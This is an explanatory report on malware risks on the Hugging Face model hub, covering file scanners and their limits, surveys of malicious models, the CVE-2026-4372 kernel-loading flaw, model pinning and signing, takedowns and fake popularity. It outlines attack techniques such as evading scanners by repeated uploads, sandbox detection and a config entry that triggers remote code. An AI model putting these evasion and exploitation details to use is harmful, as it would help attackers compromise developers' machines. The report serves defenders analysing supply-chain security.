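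The scan can take a few minutes, and the file has no badge until it finishes. A scan that ends in an error leaves no badge either, so visitors can't tell whether a file is still waiting to be scanned or its scan has failed.

Hugging Face runs a separate check on pickle files, which reads a file's instructions without executing them. It lists the functions the file would import next to the file and highlights suspicious ones. Loading weights normally requires only functions that rebuild tables of numbers, so a function that runs system commands stands out. Hugging Face warns that this check is "not 100% foolproof" and leaves users responsible for deciding whether a file is safe.

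The hub also shows scan results from outside companies. Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, looks for attacks hidden in pickle files, Keras models and other formats. Hugging Face says Guardian benefits from the reports of independent bug hunters. JFrog's scanner analyses what the code inside a model file does before flagging it as malicious.

VirusTotal, a Google service that combines the verdicts of many antivirus programs, joined them in October 2025. VirusTotal (2025) announced that its results would appear on each file's page, with a link to a full public report. According to Hugging Face's announcement, the hub looks up the file's hash in VirusTotal's database and doesn't send the file itself. If nobody has submitted the file to VirusTotal, there is no verdict to show.

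| Scanner | What it inspects | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | Every file, at each commit | An "ok" or "infected" badge |
| Hugging Face's pickle scan | The functions that a pickle imports | A list of imports, with suspicious ones highlighted |
| Protect AI's Guardian | Files in public repositories, for attacks in pickle, Keras and other formats | A result and a report |
| JFrog | Code inside model files, and what it does | A result and a report |
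| VirusTotal | Whether antivirus programs already know the file | A result and a link to the public report |

Hugging Face's page on pickles says that ClamAV doesn't detect attacks in them, but this may be out of date. Cisco, which develops ClamAV, has since announced that an updated version, with detection designed for AI models, would scan every public file on the hub. In July 2026, the menu of Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* still listed Protect AI and JFrog among the scanners but had no page for VirusTotal, though that partnership may have continued.

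Protect AI and Hugging Face reported that by 1 April 2025 Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories. It had found unsafe or suspicious features in 51,700 models, or about one for every 27 repositories. In October 2025 Hugging Face said that VirusTotal covered more than 2.2 million public model and dataset repositories.

These figures don't show how well the scanners could analyze the files they scanned. Hugging Face labeled Digregorio and colleagues' skops attack files "Safe" although no scanner on the site supported that format. The labels would be more informative if they distinguished files in which scanners found nothing from files they couldn't check.

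### Why a warning doesn't stop a download

Hugging Face's documentation describes badges and messages but no rule that stops people from downloading an infected file. The flagged sentiment classifier that Nguyen and colleagues studied had more than 655,000 downloads, so a warning doesn't make a model unavailable.

Many users also never see the warning, because it appears on the website and most developers load models by address. Transformers doesn't check a repository's security status before downloading its files. A company that wants to block flagged models has to add its own check, for example by restricting its servers' downloads to an internal store of approved models.

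The documentation advises the owner of a flagged repository to remove the suspicious file, after which the repository "will appear back as safe". This is fair to an honest publisher who uploaded an old pickle, but later visitors may see no warning that the repository was recently dangerous.

Most of the 51,700 flagged models in Protect AI's count are probably harmless, and blocking them all would break the programs of people who have used them for years. Hugging Face could instead block only files that several scanners identify as known malware, which should lead to fewer mistakes. Its documentation doesn't explain why it hasn't done this.

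### What researchers have found

JFrog drew wide attention to malicious models in early 2024, when it scanned Hugging Face for known exploits and flagged about 100 models. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says other researchers may have uploaded some of them. One model opened a connection to an address on a South Korean research network, which would fit an experiment. Even so, anyone who loaded that model would have given somebody else access to their machine.

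Later that year Zhao, Wang and colleagues published *Models Are Codes* (2024), which describes a detection system called MalHug. They ran it for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. MalHug worked in several stages:

1. It extracted the Python scripts that some datasets used to load themselves, and unpacked the code hidden in model files.

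2. It traced how data moved through that code. A script that reads a password file is not necessarily harmful, nor is one that contacts a server, but a script that sends the contents of the password file to the server probably is.

3. It compared the code with patterns typical of known attacks, such as a reverse shell, and sorted the results by type.

MalHug scanned more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets and found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset loading scripts, or about one model in 7,700 and one dataset in 20,000. A scanner that only opened model weights would have missed the scripts.

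In 2025 ReversingLabs found two more malicious models that Hugging Face's scanners had not marked as unsafe. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* reported that ReversingLabs researcher Karlo Zanki thought the models looked more like a test of a new method than an active attack.

These surveys suggest that confirmed malicious models are far rarer than flagged ones. MalHug's rate of confirmed models is almost 300 times lower than Guardian's rate of flagged ones. The surveys don't show whether the hub is becoming more dangerous. JFrog's and MalHug's totals are similar, and some models may be in both. Düzgün's 2026 scan found only five malicious models, but it looked for one particular kind of attack.

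### Why scanners miss ordinary scripts

The attackers behind the fake Privacy Filter, the fake Qwen2 models and the AI-run campaign that JFrog reported all used Python code that drew no effective warning. File scanners have difficulty judging such code, partly because there is nothing wrong with its format. A system command is also normal in a setup script, whereas a pickle of weights has no need to run one.

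Antivirus programs usually recognise a file because someone has seen it, or something like it, before. An attacker who writes a new script, or asks an AI model to write one, has a file that matches nothing in the database. A hash lookup is even easier to defeat, because changing one character changes the hash.

The scanner could instead run the script in an isolated environment and watch what it does, but attackers have ways to evade this too. The infostealer in the fake Privacy Filter checked for virtual machines, and its loader fetched its instructions from an online note that the attackers could have left harmless until the scan was over. Running every script would also take much more computing than reading it.

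Because Hugging Face's scan results are public, an attacker can upload a file, see whether it gets a warning, and change it until it doesn't. In *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits describes uploading a malicious pickle to a test repository and confirming that the scanners missed it. The company concluded that attackers could still easily get around the current scanners.

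Many pickle scanners work from a list of dangerous functions, but Python has so many functions that it is hard to list every one an attacker might misuse. Hugging Face's documentation proposes listing permitted functions instead and warning about anything else. An unfamiliar attack would then cause a warning, but so would a harmless model with an unusual design, until somebody added its functions to the list.

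Such a list would not work for scripts, because developers need to be free to do almost anything in them. Language models may be more useful here. VirusTotal is developing Code Insight, a tool that uses them to explain how a piece of code behaves. Checking scripts this way would cost little, because few repositories contain custom code. At an assumed price of one cent per file, a model could read all 128,487 Python files that Siddiq and colleagues collected from five platforms for about $1,300.

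A language model scanning loader.py in the fake Privacy Filter could have detected that a function supposedly checking files for damage was fetching a hidden command. A determined attacker would try to write code that looks innocent to the model too, but a scanner that analyzes the purpose of code would be harder to fool than one that compares patterns.

### How false alarms weaken warnings

A stricter scanner can catch more attacks, but it also flags more harmless files. JFrog (2025) argued that false alarms overwhelm security teams and make them less alert to real threats. Developers who repeatedly see "unsafe" labels on harmless models are likewise likely to ignore later warnings.

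JFrog says its technology reduced false alarms by 96%. Suppose older scanners flagged 100 models, of which five were malicious, so that one warning in 20 was right. If the improved scanner still caught all five and removed 96% of the 95 false alarms, about four false alarms would remain. More than half of the warnings would then be right, and users would have good reason to take them seriously.

The percentage comes from JFrog, which sells the scanner, and it covers only false alarms. A scanner that never flagged anything would also have no false alarms. To judge the improvement, readers would also need to know how many malicious models the scanner missed, ideally in a test with attacks its developers hadn't seen.

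Hugging Face's display may reduce the benefit. It shows the results of several scanners together, and one may mark a file as suspicious while another marks it as harmless. A security specialist can compare the two reports, but someone who wants to try a model for five minutes has to choose which one to trust, and may well choose the harmless result so they can continue.

### The flaw behind CVE-2026-4372

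Safer defaults protect people who never look at a label. Safetensors keeps code out of the weights, and trust_remote_code is off unless the user switches it on. CVE-2026-4372, the Transformers flaw that Pluto Security found, bypassed the trust_remote_code protection without a malicious weights file or a visible script.

When Transformers loads a model, it copies the entries in config.json into memory. Before the fix, it accepted every entry, including some that only the library was supposed to set. One of these internal entries selects the code for attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the others.

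In March 2025 Hugging Face had added a way to fetch faster versions of this code, called kernels, from repositories on the hub. If the entry in a model's settings looked like a repository address, Transformers downloaded the Python package at that address and imported it without checking trust_remote_code. Importing the package ran any instructions it contained. An attacker needed one repository with a plausible model, another with the harmful kernel, and a single line in the model's settings pointing to the kernel. The weights and model card didn't have to contain anything unusual.

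The developers had partly anticipated the danger. Pluto Security found that Transformers removed the internal entry when saving a model's settings, but not when reading settings from a stranger.

Hugging Face changed Transformers to ignore the internal entry in downloaded settings and to require trust_remote_code for kernels from outside its official collection. The second change is stronger because it still applies if an attacker finds another way to request a kernel. Pluto would have preferred a list of permitted settings to a list of forbidden ones, for the same reason that a list of permitted functions is safer for pickles.

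Pluto counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable Transformers versions between August 2025 and March 2026. But the attack also needed an add-on package called kernels, which had about 1.7 million downloads in that period, or 0.7% as many. These figures suggest that most installations of Transformers weren't exposed. The flaw is still worth taking seriously because, according to Pluto, the add-on is common on servers with graphics cards, which often hold valuable passwords and data.

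Pluto reported the flaw on 23 February 2026. An automatic system closed the report as a duplicate of an unrelated 2024 report, so Pluto contacted Hugging Face another way. The corrected version came out on 4 March, but its release notes mentioned the security problem in only one line among routine changes. The flaw wasn't listed in the public database until 24 May, 81 days after the fix. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

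Delaying the details gives users time to update before attackers learn how the flaw works. Here the corrected code was public from the start, so a skilled attacker could have worked out the flaw from it, while ordinary users had little reason to update quickly. A short, prominent notice on 4 March telling people to update would have helped users more than attackers.

Researchers have found similar problems elsewhere. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes a flaw in Transformers 5.2.0 in which the loading code for the LightGlue model overrode the user's trust_remote_code setting. Mascellino's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (2026) reports three such flaws in Hugging Face's library for image models. In 2025 PyTorch had to fix a flaw that let a crafted file escape its restricted mode for opening weights. On 6 November 2026, Transformers also strengthened the restricted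 engine that runs chat templates, according to Releasebot's *Hugging Face Release Notes*.

Leaving trust_remote_code off is still sensible, because it blocks any attack that doesn't exploit such a flaw. More generally, Pluto advises loading unfamiliar models in an isolated environment that holds no passwords and has limited internet access. An attacker who gets past the setting would then find little to steal and have trouble sending it anywhere.

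### Pinned versions

A developer who loads a model by its address alone gets the publisher's latest upload. They can instead pin the model, which means requesting one exact commit by its identifier. The identifier depends on the contents of the repository, so the publisher can't change the files without changing the identifier.

Pinning protects against models that are safe at first and become harmful later. Pinning one of Mir2k's GGUF models early would have kept its harmless chat template, but also the trojan. Pinning the fake Privacy Filter would only have kept the malicious script.

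A pinned model may also depend on something outside its repository, such as the online note that held the fake Privacy Filter's instructions. In an attack through CVE-2026-4372, the harmful kernel would have been in a second repository, so pinning the model would not necessarily have pinned the kernel. A developer who pins a model therefore needs to know what else the model downloads.

The main drawback of pinning a model is that it doesn't receive corrections. If the publisher repairs a dangerous file, programs pinned to the old version will keep loading the dangerous one. Companies that pin their models need someone to review new versions and decide when to switch, which small teams may not have time for.

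### Signed models

Hugging Face lets publishers digitally sign their commits with a program called GPG, so users can check who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since. The publisher signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Hugging Face says a signature shows where a file came from but not that it is safe.

An infostealer on the publisher's computer could take the secret key, and the thief could then sign malware in the publisher's name. Users also have to find the right public key and notice if it changes.

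*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn et al., 2025) proposes a different system, in which publishers sign their models with Sigstore, a free service that many open-source software projects already use. The publisher logs in with an existing identity, such as a company email account. Sigstore confirms the identity, issues a certificate that lasts only a few minutes, and records the signature in a public log. The publisher has no permanent key to lose, and the log makes it harder for somebody to misuse the publisher's identity unnoticed. The paper also describes how publishers could use signed statements to prove facts about their training data.

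Signatures would be most useful against an attacker who takes over a genuine address. If DentalAI, the invented company whose deleted account a stranger registered, had signed its models, the stranger could not sign a replacement as DentalAI, and a clinic's program could refuse to load it.

Signatures would do much less against lookalikes. The people behind Open-OSS/privacy-filter could have truthfully signed their repository as Open-OSS. A user would notice the problem only if they knew the signature should belong to OpenAI, and in that case they could also have spotted the fake by reading the namespace. A tick beside the word "signed" might even have made the fake more convincing.

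The software therefore has to check the signature against a name the user chose in advance. A signature that people see only on a web page would have the same weakness as the "Verified" badge, which doesn't appear when a program loads a model.

### Removing repositories after reports

Hugging Face usually acts quickly once someone reports malware. Within about a day, it took down the fake Privacy Filter, the GGUF models that Düzgün found and the repositories in the AI-run campaign that JFrog described.

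Noticing the malware takes longer. Outside researchers found each of these campaigns, and Pluto criticises Hugging Face for relying on their posts instead of catching malicious uploads itself. The six anthfu repositories, which used almost the same loader as the fake Privacy Filter, were already online in April. If someone had reported them then, Hugging Face might have recognised the loader in May.

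After each takedown, Hugging Face could search for related repositories that contain close copies of the removed script. This would be a simple addition to its existing scans. The company may already do this privately, but the second wave of fake Qwen2 models came only days after it removed the first.

The rules are not always clear for other dangerous models. Stokel-Walker reported in November 2026 that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but still hosted many others that could serve the same purpose. Those models may help attackers harm others, but they don't infect the person who downloads them. Hardly anyone would defend a hidden infostealer, but judging these models requires a view about which uses are acceptable.

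### Popularity figures since May 2026

Since the fake Privacy Filter attack, Hugging Face does not appear to have announced any change to how it counts downloads, ranks trending models, opens accounts or detects bots. Its *Changelog* lists five new features between 28 May and 30 June 2026, the weeks after the attack, and none deals with fake popularity.

Two of the five features could help a little. A new filter lets visitors hide fine-tuned, merged and compressed models and see only original ones. This would remove many honest adaptations from a search and make an official model easier to find, but a fake could still appear if its publisher presented it as an original. The other feature lets publishers upload from automated build systems without storing a secret key there that an attacker could steal.

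Hugging Face may already remove some fake downloads from its counts. In *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, a March 2026 discussion on a Hugging Face data project's page, yjernite lists several things that affect the figures. One is whether "some downloads are identified as spam" and whether they are removed in advance or afterwards. This suggests that filtering exists or has at least been discussed, but yjernite doesn't say what Hugging Face treats as spam or how quickly it acts. Two months later the fake Privacy Filter displayed 244,000 downloads, so any filter in use then didn't prevent that.

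Retroactive filtering might explain why some all-time download totals fell in June 2026, but so might a software error. *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* cites a June 2025 case in which Hugging Face staff blamed a bug for download figures that had stopped updating. The decrease therefore isn't evidence of a campaign against fake downloads.

Publishing the exact ranking formula would help attackers as well as honest publishers. Hugging Face could still help users judge popularity figures by revealing less. For example, it could report how many suspicious likes and downloads it removes each month, and whether a new account's likes count towards the trending list. It could also show its internal download count, which counts one download per user per day, beside the public figure.

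### What Nvidia's purchase could change

On 3 September 2026 the chip company Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026), who runs Nvidia, promised that the hub would stay open to models from every developer and that users would not need Nvidia's chips. He also said Nvidia could help improve the platform's safety, but he announced no plans for the hub's scanners, download counts or rankings.

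Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face has had no documented effect on what the hub scans, flags or removes. The companies still need regulators' approval and expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the US Justice Department has asked whether Nvidia could use the hub to harm its rivals.

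Nvidia could afford more reviewers and better scanners. It also publishes more than 500 models on Hugging Face, so it would own the trending list while competing for places on it. If the ranking formula stays secret, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a change is meant to stop bots or to favour Nvidia's models. That is another reason to explain, at least in general terms, how the list works. Nobody has reported any such favouritism.

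### Should someone check a model before it goes online?

Hugging Face could hold each upload until it passes a review, as app stores do. The simplest version would wait for the existing scans to finish. This would delay publishers by a few minutes and prevent people from downloading unscanned files. It would be worth doing, but it would not have stopped the recent campaigns, because the scanners didn't detect the malicious scripts.

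Human reviewers could have recognised some of them. The number of public models grew by roughly 300,000 between June and late November 2026, or around 1,800 a day. If each took 15 minutes to review, Hugging Face would need about 56 people working eight hours every day for new models alone. It would also need to review changes to existing models, since an attacker could otherwise easily evade review by uploading a clean model and adding malware after it passed.

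Most of this work would protect very few people, because so many models are rarely downloaded. Hugging Face found in its spring 2026 report that the 200 most popular models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Researchers also use the hub to share unfinished work, small experiments and models for rare languages. A delay of several days would inconvenience them, and some would move to a site with fewer rules and perhaps no scanners.

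Compulsory review would also make false alarms more harmful. A false alarm on Hugging Face now puts a misleading label on a model, but under compulsory review it could keep the model offline. If every model Guardian flagged had been blocked, up to 51,700 would have been held back by April 2025, most of them probably for no good reason.

A better compromise would be for Hugging Face to let anyone publish but review repositories before promoting them. It could keep models from new accounts off the trending list until someone had read their scripts and compared the publisher with that of the original model. Reviewing 20 such models a day would take one person about five hours. Hugging Face could run the same check when a new repository passed a few thousand downloads and whenever a reviewed repository's code changed.

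This would have put the fake Privacy Filter in front of a reviewer before it reached first place, and probably MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny long before it had 28,000 downloads. Inflating a download count would also bring the review forward. It would not protect people who follow a link from elsewhere, and an attacker targeting a single company might never need the trending list.
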